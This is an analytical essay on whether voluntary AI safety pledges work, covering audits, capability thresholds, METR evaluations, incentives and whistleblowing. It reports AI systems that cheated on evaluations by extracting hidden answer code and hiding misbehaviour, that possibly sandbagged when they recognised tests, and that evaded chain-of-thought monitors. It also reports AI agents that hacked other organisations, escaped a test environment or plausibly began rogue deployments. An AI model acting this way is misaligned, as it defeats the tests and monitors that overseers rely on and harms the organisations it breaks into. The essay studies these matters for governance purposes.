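Even a precise pledge does not bind a company that refuses to make it. *The Week in AI Governance*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, reports that when the European Union offered developers a code of practice in 2025, Meta said it would not sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, so Meta still had to obey the act. No comparable law binds a company that stays out of the White House Accord. Microsoft representatives and Amazon's founder were at the White House on the day of the signing, but neither company is among the six signatories listed in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

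If any single developer could cause a catastrophe, one company that breaks its pledge or never makes one can matter a great deal. Suppose ten companies can build a dangerous model, all ten have promised to hold it back until it is safe, and each has a 95% chance of keeping its word in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten keep it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Over three years, the chance falls to about 21%. Assuming independence is probably too optimistic, since a company that sees a rival break its promise has more reason to break its own. An eleventh developer that made no promise could also release such a model, even if the other ten kept theirs.

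Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who signed the Accord, makes this argument himself. On 30 November 2026, he published an outline for legislation in which he welcomed initiatives like the Accord. But he argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He wrote, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

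A willing developer may volunteer much less than it would accept from a law that applied to everyone. Amodei suggests requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. InfoCom reported that his own company, Anthropic, plans to try a wait of 14 days.

The argument about holdouts is convincing within one country but less so across borders, because Congress cannot make a Chinese developer test its models or sign a pledge. Amodei proposes pairing domestic rules with tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which could slow developers that American safety rules cannot reach.

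### Marking their own homework

At the close of the Bletchley summit on 2 November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that until then the only people testing new AI models for safety had been the companies developing them, and that "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework" (UK government, 2023). He announced an agreement with the companies for governments to test models too, with Britain's new AI Safety Institute in a leading role. Because this was an agreement, governments still depended on the companies' cooperation to carry out the tests. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said at the same summit that voluntary commitments were good but "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

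The homework comparison understates the problem. Under most safety frameworks, the company also writes the questions and sets the pass mark, which a pupil marking her own work usually doesn't do. Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy lab at Berkeley, told Tech Brew (2023) that the companies behind the White House commitments wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded". Karpf adds that the graders have a lot of money at stake. He writes that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, Anthropic is winning the AI race and claims a potential market of $30 trillion.

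External audits would help, though critics and defenders disagree about who should choose the auditor. Cato likes that the Accord leaves the choice to the company, which avoids the usual problems of government licensing. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington policy group, proposed a fuller system in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026). Developers would publish frameworks that met federal standards, and the government would examine them. The government would also accredit private verifiers and, in the final phase, assign one to each area of risk.

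The critics have the stronger argument. An auditor who hopes for another contract from the same company has an incentive to be lenient, and having the government assign auditors removes most of that incentive. Outside auditors need good access because they know the models less well than the people who built them, but this has little to do with who should choose the auditors.

### When the first failure is the last

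Wildeford doubts that society can learn from AI disasters the way Pennsylvania learned from the Austin Dam. A dam shows signs of structural stress before it breaks, and the damage is local. An AI system could do harm all over the world at once, and it might be impossible to contain by the time it started to behave unexpectedly.

This is a strong argument against waiting for a disaster, but it doesn't apply only to pledges, since legislators often wait for one too, as Pennsylvania's did. Under a good if-then commitment, the company is supposed to act on a test result before anyone gets hurt. The argument therefore counts against pledges only to the extent that companies test badly or ignore the results.

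Some AI failures have also been survivable. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic then confirmed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems three times, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Everyone had a chance to learn from these break-ins, but an engineered pathogen might not allow that. The argument is therefore strongest for biological weapons and for systems that people cannot shut down.

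### False reassurance and safety washing

A company can be guilty of safety washing even if it fully keeps its promise. The commentary blog AI Central makes this charge against the White House Accord in *Incumbent Advantage*. It says each signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and some board oversight of AI, so the companies had agreed to do what they were already doing. If that is right, the public would learn very little from the signatories' perfect compliance. The Accord might still be useful if it made those practices harder to abandon. To prove safety washing, a critic has to compare what a company did before and after it signed, and few critics have done so.

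The more serious objection is that pledges lull people into thinking somebody has dealt with the danger. A reader of Wildeford's essay warned that they might therefore be "actually counter-productive", because the technology is moving too fast for society to relax even briefly.

Research on other industries makes this plausible. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) cites studies in which people who trusted the fuel industry were less likely to support rules on petrol supply, and people who distrusted industry were more likely to support limits on fossil fuels. It hypothesises that trust in AI companies will likewise reduce support for regulating them. But pledges would do harm in this way only if they also increased trust in the companies, which these studies did not test.

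Polling suggests that company pledges have not reassured the American public. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey published on 22 September 2026, three-quarters of Americans said AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage, according to The News International. Companies had been making pledges for more than three years by then, though the summer's hacks had also given people good reason to worry. The poll cannot show how worried people would have been without the pledges. It also does not measure the mood of legislators. A pledge might reassure them, or at least give them a reason to put off a law.

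### Rules agreed in private

In August 2026, critics argued that secret rules can also make a voluntary scheme harmful. The White House had developed a framework under which companies could submit their most capable models for government review before release, but chose not to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation immediately objected, writing, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Its president, Brad Carson, compared AI companies to banks, arguing that outside auditors have to know what counts as a violation and savers have to know that strong standards apply to the institutions holding their money (Rocco, *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*). By Donelan's yardstick, a secret framework fails on both of the parts that concern outsiders,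 because they don't know what triggers a response or what the response will be.

Smaller developers also worried about losing customers. According to Nolan, the framework reportedly covered only closed models, which customers can use but not download, and appeared to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some developers of open models feared that customers would prefer closed ones as "government-approved". In September, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework. They included the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute, which seldom agree about regulation. They warned that rules shared only with the largest companies could distort the market and enable regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release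 of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

Nobody has yet shown that this happened. Forlini reported that various smaller companies attended the White House meeting on the framework, although a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed it. Some observers also thought companies outside the review might benefit, because they would face fewer hurdles while catching up with the leaders. The case for publication is the same whichever effect is larger, because outsiders cannot hold anyone to rules they have never seen.

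The complaint about secrecy does not apply to most of the pledges, because the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the companies' safety frameworks are all public.

The complaint about capture also applies to laws. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture" because big laboratories can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot, Ya Libnan reported. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $40 million. Legislators could exempt small developers, but safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and alter them. The danger of capture is therefore a reason to write rules in public and think hard about whom they cover, but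 it is not a strong reason to prefer either pledges or laws.

### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Defenders and critics share more ground than their language suggests. Karnofsky and Wildeford expect to need law eventually, and the Center for AI Safety accepts that frameworks have some use. Much of what still divides the two camps is a matter of fact:

1. **Do companies notice dangers in their own models?** Defenders say the people who build a model know it best. Critics doubt that a company will look hard for a result that could delay its product.
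2. **What would make a company act on a warning?** Trump believes that executives will act because their companies are at stake. Critics believe that the money to be made from a release will usually count for more.
3. **Do companies keep their pledges?** Defenders expect public scrutiny to hold companies to their word, while critics expect them to do whatever is cheapest and rewrite the rest.
4. **What did companies do when warnings came in 2025 and 2026?** Defenders can cite OpenAI's decision to cancel a release that no law forbade. Critics can cite the break-ins that came before it.
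5. **Do pledges survive competition?** A careful company may lose customers to a careless one, and the two sides disagree about how long it will put up with that.
6. **What did voluntary programmes achieve in other industries?** Wildeford cites aviation as a success. A fair test has to ask whether the companies that joined a programme improved because of it or were better to begin with.
7. **Do pledges lead to law or delay it?** Wildeford sees them as drafts of later legislation, whereas critics fear that they give legislators an excuse to wait.

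## Whether companies notice dangers in their own models

A company can keep every promise in its safety framework and still release a dangerous model, because most of the promises take effect only once the company has found the danger. Even a model's developers learn what it can do largely by testing it, though defenders of pledges are right that developers know it best. The newest models are approaching the limits of what those tests can measure.

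### From a test score to a threshold

Companies define most of their thresholds in words. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a model reaches OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological and chemical risk if it gives people with only basic technical training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. Staff can only run substitute tests of the kind Karnofsky described and judge whether the combined scores mean the model has reached that level. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. xAI and Magic rely more on numerical benchmarks, which are easier for outsiders to check.

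A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model might have scored higher with better prompts or tools. Testers therefore try to draw out a model's best performance, which they call elicitation. Only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared covered elicitation. The other five were from Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI.

Because a low test score does not prove that a model is safe, companies often act before they have proof of danger. A careful company applies safeguards if its tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic gave this reason in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. This approach is cautious, but it makes the announcement of a crossed threshold less informative, because the company may have found a real danger or may only lack tests hard enough to rule one out.

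### Missed alarms and false alarms

Suppose companies build 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Their test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, producing 8 true alarms, 9 false alarms and 2 misses. More than half the alarms are false, even though the test's error rates seem acceptable, so an executive who wants to doubt a particular alarm has a reasonable excuse.

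A company can make the threshold stricter by lowering the score that triggers a response. The table compares the original threshold with a stricter and a looser one, again with invented numbers.

| Threshold | True alarms | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter (a lower score triggers a response) | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| Original | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Looser (only a higher score triggers a response) | 5 | 3 | 5 |

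The stricter threshold catches one more dangerous model but also causes 18 more false alarms. If each false alarm costs $100 million in delay, the change is worth making only if missing a dangerous model does more than $1.8 billion of damage. A government worried about a pandemic would accept that trade. The company might not, because it bears the full cost of the delay but only some of the damage. Even an honest company with a decent test may therefore choose a threshold that is too loose for everyone else. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better test, because moving the threshold reduces one kind only by increasing the other.

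A pass also becomes weaker evidence of safety as models improve and more of them become dangerous. If 50 of the 100 models are dangerous and the test is as accurate as before, it produces 40 true alarms and only 5 false ones, so people should take an alarm much more seriously. But it misses 10 dangerous models, so nearly one in five of the 55 that pass is dangerous, compared with about one in forty when dangerous models were rare.

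### When models outgrow the tests

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much an AI model can do unaided. METR explains the calculation in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance at a task that would take a skilled newcomer two hours, though the model may finish much faster.

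The method needs some tasks that are too hard for the model, because without them the data don't constrain the upper end of the curve. Such tasks have been scarce. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest, and its estimated horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours, as Understanding AI reported. In March, METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

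The problem was clearest in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Excluding attempts with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

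It is not obvious which scoring rule a safety team should prefer. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task, but it has shown some skill at getting around restrictions, which is one of the team's worries.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test did not settle it, and some of the evidence came from the model's developer.

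The trend in AI time horizons is not a simple guide either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are not much harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises fairly steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A company that uses the trend to decide how early to set its warning mark could easily set it too early or too late.

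METR has since updated its tests. The title of the November report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) sums up the situation: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The new collection includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 16-hour warning applied to the old collection, so it does not imply a permanent limit. The models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

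That result raises the opposite worry, that ordinary tests exaggerate what models can do. The research institute Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees, even though two of them had the top scores on its general index of AI capabilities. The commentator Ramez Naam makes a similar case from company data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that the length of real internal tasks OpenAI's models could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark.

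Both findings are good reasons to expect some false alarms about AI replacing researchers. They are weaker reasons to expect false alarms about hacking, because an attempt to break into a network either works or doesn't, which makes it much more like the well-defined tasks that models do best.

### Models that recognise a test

Testers assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere, but that assumption is becoming less reliable. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the environment in which it was being evaluated. OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, than in GPT-6 Astra, according to system card passages quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers.

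A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would make the calculation above unreliable. If the two misses in the example were bad luck, a different test would probably catch at least one. But a model that recognises tests may pass the second for the same reason it passed the first. More capable models may also be better at recognising tests, in which case the misses would be concentrated among the models that could do the most harm.

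GPT-6.2 Astra's results on biology tests are hard to interpret. Its scores fell slightly on some of OpenAI's own tests. Among outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Zvi thinks the model probably detected that it was being tested and underperformed. Nobody has shown this, and the mixed results might instead come from differences between the tests or in how readily the model refused to answer. OpenAI had to decide from these results whether the model had passed a threshold.

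METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because a company that catches such things would probably catch worse. METR would be more worried by a later model that seemed much better behaved, since it might only have learned to avoid detection. It added that conventional pre-release tests cannot settle the question, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

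### Danger before release

Many safeguards apply only when a company releases a model to the public. This makes sense for some dangers, since a terrorist cannot use a model that only the company's staff can access unless he steals it. But a model that acts against its developer's wishes, or speeds up AI research beyond anyone's ability to supervise it, is dangerous as soon as staff start using it. A company that waits until just before release to test its model thoroughly may already have relied on that model for months.

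Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" level needs security controls during development, but the full safeguards only have to be ready before deployment. At "Critical", OpenAI requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans to release the model. When OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached "High" for self-improvement, it called the model its first *externally released* one to do so, which leaves open whether an internal model had reached that level earlier.

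Internal use can also make a company's tests for danger less reliable. One danger OpenAI lists in the same system card is that a model could alter evaluation code or results, or mislead researchers about experiments. If nobody notices, the company will test the next model with faulty tools.

Events at Anthropic in 2026 show how much more a company can know about its AI progress than the public does. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks there and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and they attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The models responsible were unreleased. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic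 using AI to speed up its own development?*. Peter Wildeford pointed out that the acceleration shows up only if one counts these internal models. Someone who followed only the public models could reasonably have concluded that little had changed.

Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR, after reading the assessment and the framework, thought the company had already crossed it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. By Donelan's standard, the public knew that the threshold existed but could not tell whether Anthropic had reached it.

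### Telling outsiders before training begins

The Seoul signatories left open what they would tell governments before training a model. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge has worked out what their promises could mean in practice. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), he suggests that before a large training run a company should disclose:

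- when it expects to start and finish, and how much computing power it will use;
- what the training data contain, for example whether they include biological sequences;
- how capable it expects the model to be, and whether the model may approach a threshold;
- how it will watch for surprises during training;
- where the computers are, who owns them and how it protects them;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

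Outsiders could check some of these answers against each other. If a company plans to use far more computing power than before but predicts hardly any new capability, officials have a reason to ask questions. Testers could also reserve time and staff in advance, instead of hearing about a model shortly before its release. After the release, anyone who had seen the plan could ask whether the company gave testers as many weeks as it promised.

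Belfield thinks this would add little burden for companies, because they need nearly all of the information for their own planning. He takes the concern about commercial secrecy more seriously. Rivals could infer costs and launch dates from the schedule, and attackers could learn from a detailed account of security. He proposes deciding item by item what is safe to publish and giving the rest to governments. The United States once required some of this reporting under the executive order that President Trump repealed.

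With early notice, the government would have learned that Anthropic's new models were coming before July, months before METR's report. But this would have closed only part of the gap, because the company would have been forecasting a model's abilities rather than testing them, and Belfield warns that training can produce surprises. His list also omits a notice that staff have begun to use the finished model, which is the most important moment for self-improvement. A company could report this in a sentence, and it would reveal less to rivals than much of what he already asks for.

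### Outside testers and earlier tests

Companies rely on more than a single test before release. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks it compared specify when or how often to test, usually during training as well as before and after deployment. Eight set conditions for halting development, not just release. Companies can also notice dangers during ordinary use. METR was reassured about GPT-5.6 Sol partly because OpenAI monitored its models closely inside the company, found incidents that way and told METR about them. The following month, however, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

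Outside testing gives a second chance to notice a danger. Suppose that in the original example an outside body runs its own test, with the same error rates but independent mistakes, and the company responds if either test raises an alarm. The expected number of misses falls from 2 to 0.4, while false alarms rise from 9 to about 17. The extra false alarms are worth accepting if a miss is very harmful, but the benefit shrinks if both tests share a weakness, such as being easy for a model to recognise.

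The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests models for the British government. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability before the system card came out and placed it among the most capable models, while the private tester Irregular found it no better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra, according to Zvi. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since GPT-6 Astra was already very capable, but OpenAI would have known less with only one of them.

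Outside testers can also examine a company's models before release. Four competing companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took part in a pilot study of the AI agents their own staff used for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR had access to the most capable internal models at all four. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. A test timed for release would find this kind of danger late.

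Outsiders can sometimes assess risks in advance too. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, METR had already judged that further small improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to create serious risks from automated research or from models copying themselves. METR could then check whether the new model fit that forecast instead of starting a new assessment. Such a forecast also covers internal models, as long as the improvements are small.

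All this access depends on the companies. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said that this had not changed its conclusions or tone, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic and say where the company had removed something important, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it will now give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. The six should be able to see dangers that would never show up in a pre-release test, but how much they can tell the public will still depend partly on Anthropic.

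## What would make a company act on a warning

Once a company's tests suggest that a model is dangerous, somebody has to decide whether to hold it back or carry on. For a company that cares only about money, a simple inequality describes the choice. The company responds to the warning if

D < p·h + q·S

Here D is the cost of the delay and p is the chance that responding prevents a serious harm. The company would bear only part of that harm, and h is that part. The chance that outsiders discover the company ignored the warning is q, and S is what it loses if they do.

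The figures in this example are invented and in millions of dollars. A delay costs 100 and has a 1% chance of preventing harm of 50,000, of which 1,000 would fall on the company. The delay is worthwhile for society because the expected saving is 500, five times the cost. The company's own expected saving is only 10, so it won't delay unless q·S is more than 90. That requires S to exceed 300 if outsiders have a 30% chance of finding out, but only 100 if they have a 90% chance.

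With these figures, society gains from a delay whenever p is above 0.2%, but a company with no fear of exposure would delay only if p were above 10%. If a warning puts p between those levels, the company does best by ignoring it, even though everyone else would want the company to act on it.

Trump's argument that companies will behave because their survival is at stake assumes that h is very large, which is sometimes true. At its offer price in November 2026, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A 1% chance of losing all of that would justify a delay costing up to $11 billion. But h is this large only if the harm would ruin the company and people could trace it to the company's model. If a terrorist got help from a model and left no record of it, the developer might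 lose nothing.

Delay is expensive too. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier, as Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, so a delay that cost it 1% of one quarter's revenue would cost about $170 million. Anthropic also has to pay $69.8 billion within a year for purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, and it would still owe that money if it delayed a release. Still, it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could afford to wait.

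### Deciding the response in advance

A company that decides in advance how it will respond to a warning can lower D, because it can build the safeguards before it needs them. If preparation cuts the cost of delay in the example from 100 to 40, the company responds once q·S is above 30 instead of 90. A published promise also raises S, because outsiders can compare the company's actions with its promise.

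Both effects depend on a specific promise. When Karnofsky compared the leading frameworks for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, OpenAI had tied each level of danger to a consequence. With safeguards in place, a model had to score "medium" or lower to be released and "high" or lower to be developed further. Google DeepMind listed possible safeguards but planned to choose among them case by case. Its executives would therefore decide how to respond just when they could see what they would lose by delaying. Karnofsky also suggested letting a red team decide when safeguards are good enough for release. The team would approve them only if its own attacks failed.

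The company can still rewrite the promise. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including the warning signs that a model was approaching it, by the time it had a model at the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that by then the company had published general thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning signs. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that in October 2024 it had changed how the levels worked. It may have had good reasons, but the main list of revisions on its website did not mention the dropped promise, which readers could find only by opening a marked-up PDF.

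A company that loosens its promise before a warning comes has less to lose by ignoring the warning, and if few people notice the change, q falls as well. One remedy would be to apply looser terms only to models whose training starts after the change, so that a company could not rewrite its promise to suit a model it had already built.

### Who can stop the work

The inequality uses a single set of numbers for the whole company, but its head of sales and its head of safety would choose very different ones. A company can therefore give a named officer or a board committee the power to stop work. This power will have little effect unless testers report directly to whoever holds it, work stops automatically when a model reaches a threshold, and nobody else can restart the work.

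The automatic stop matters because work usually continues by default. California alleges that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during a training run on 20 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened.

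A committee may also care about people outside the company. Suppose its members count each dollar of harm to others as a fraction w of a dollar of harm to the company. In the example, others would suffer 49,000 of the harm, so a delay is worth 490 to them on average. The committee will order the delay, even if nobody would ever find out, if 490w is more than 90, which means w must be above about 18%.

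Anthropic has given people outside its management some formal power of this kind. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, but the seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the shareholder vote. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Zvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The founders' control prevents impatient public shareholders from outvoting them and forcing an early release, but it also lets the founders carry on when outsiders would stop.

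At most companies, a chief executive could dismiss a safety officer they consider too cautious. A committee that hears about test results only from management may never learn that it had a reason to act.

### Making the company argue that a model is safe

Under a safety case requirement, a company may not release a model while nobody is sure whether it is safe enough. The company must first write an argument that the model is safe enough, and a reviewer who did not help write the argument must accept it.

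The company starts with a claim, such as that releasing the model will not lead to a biological attack. It then breaks the claim into parts and gives evidence for each. Suppose its staff think there is a 50% chance that the model could give a terrorist decisive help, a 10% chance that he would get past the filter, and a 20% chance that the people monitoring use would miss him. If the two safeguards fail independently, the chance of disaster is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1%. If a reviewer then notices that both safeguards rely on the same software, so that anyone who beats the filter will also escape the monitors, the chance rises to 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%.

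The reviewer has raised p in the inequality to 5%. The company's own expected saving from the delay therefore rises from 10 to 50, and society's rises from 500 to 2,500. The document also records what the company knew and when, which a court may later want to read.

But people who write a safety case usually want to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the engineers and officials responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and so missed the hazard. AI developers also have worse evidence, partly because models may recognise when they are being tested, as Anthropic warned its investors.

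### Raising the chance of discovery

An external auditor mainly raises q, the chance of discovery. She takes the company's framework, picks some recent models, and compares the test records with what the company then did. If this raises q from 30% to 90%, the loss needed to make the company act falls from 300 to 100. But if her report stays confidential, the board learns about the failure while customers and regulators do not, and the company may lose very little. Much therefore depends on how reviewers are chosen, what they can access, and what is redacted from published risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate provisions for each.

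An audit may take place months after the decision, while an embedded evaluator can see a warning when the company still has time to act. This makes discovery more likely and more useful. Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. If he is right, Anthropic has volunteered to raise q but not D.

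Investigators may also take an interest in evaluators. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 2026 inquiry into AI companies included METR, whose researchers had analysed incidents for both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a regulator can obtain evaluators' records, ignoring their findings becomes riskier for a company, but the company might respond by letting evaluators see less.

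Whistleblowers raise q at very little cost, because they already know what happened. An employee who sees the company ignore a warning needs somewhere to report it and protection from dismissal. California law protects some employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks. If a tip about securities fraud leads to penalties above $1 million, the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay the person who provided it between 10% and 30% of the money. But ignoring a dangerous test result is securities fraud only if the company has misled investors about it.

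Employees who expose a danger still risk losing a lot of money. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or else lose shares they had already earned. It dropped the terms after journalists reported them. Even without such a clause, employees have a reason to keep quiet when so much of their wealth is in company stock. Many of Anthropic's shareholders cannot sell most of their stock for up to 180 days after the flotation. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of theirs from the first day, but one who exposed a danger during the restricted period might still wipe out a good part of her savings.

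Publication could bring q close to 100% if companies published everything. California says that when it sued OpenAI, the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested the claim, and it does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. If it is right, the public had heard of at most about a third of the incidents. OpenAI adopted a framework for disclosing incidents in September 2026 and said it would put transparency first even when it was unsure how much an incident mattered, according to a Bulgarian report, 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*. A federal task force has since ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, Infobae reported.

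However, a company's openness can be used against it. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, supports his case partly with OpenAI's own research on how hard its models are to supervise. A company that sees this may publish less or run fewer tests that could embarrass it. Governments could reduce this temptation by penalising a company less for a danger it reports promptly than for one that others discover. They would also have to require the tests, because a company can't report dangers it hasn't looked for.

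### Customers and insurers

A large customer can write a company's safety promise into a contract, so that breaking it costs money. A government department might require certain tests, demand notice of incidents, and keep the right to cancel. In the example, suppose the company would lose a contract worth 200 in profit if the department found out that it had ignored a warning. At a 30% chance of discovery, the expected loss is 60, which is less than the 90 needed to make the company act. At 90%, the expected loss is 180, and the company acts. Under American law, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can also owe the government three times what the government lost.

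Purchasing terms lose their force when an agency depends on a model that only two or three companies can supply, because the companies know its officials will hesitate to cancel. Private customers may be less dependent. In October 2026 Reuters reported, according to 24 Chasa, that large American banks were restricting outside AI agents' access to customers' accounts. The banks did this to protect themselves, but the restrictions also give AI companies a commercial reason to make their agents more reliable.

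Insurance by itself makes the problem worse, because it reduces h, the company's share of the harm. It helps only if the premium depends on how the company behaves. Suppose the law made the company liable for up to 20,000 of the harm and required it to insure that amount. An insurer that set the premium at the expected loss would charge 200 if the company ignored the warning and almost nothing if it responded. Spending 100 on a delay would then save the company almost 200 in premiums.

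An insurer has to know about the warning to set the premium, so it needs access much like an auditor's. It also needs to estimate how often disasters happen, and there is hardly any record for the worst AI risks. Many clients may use the same model, so a single flaw could produce claims from all of them at once. Insurers can respond by capping payouts or excluding AI altogether, but then they don't cover the largest harms, which matter most here.

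### Negligence and industry practice

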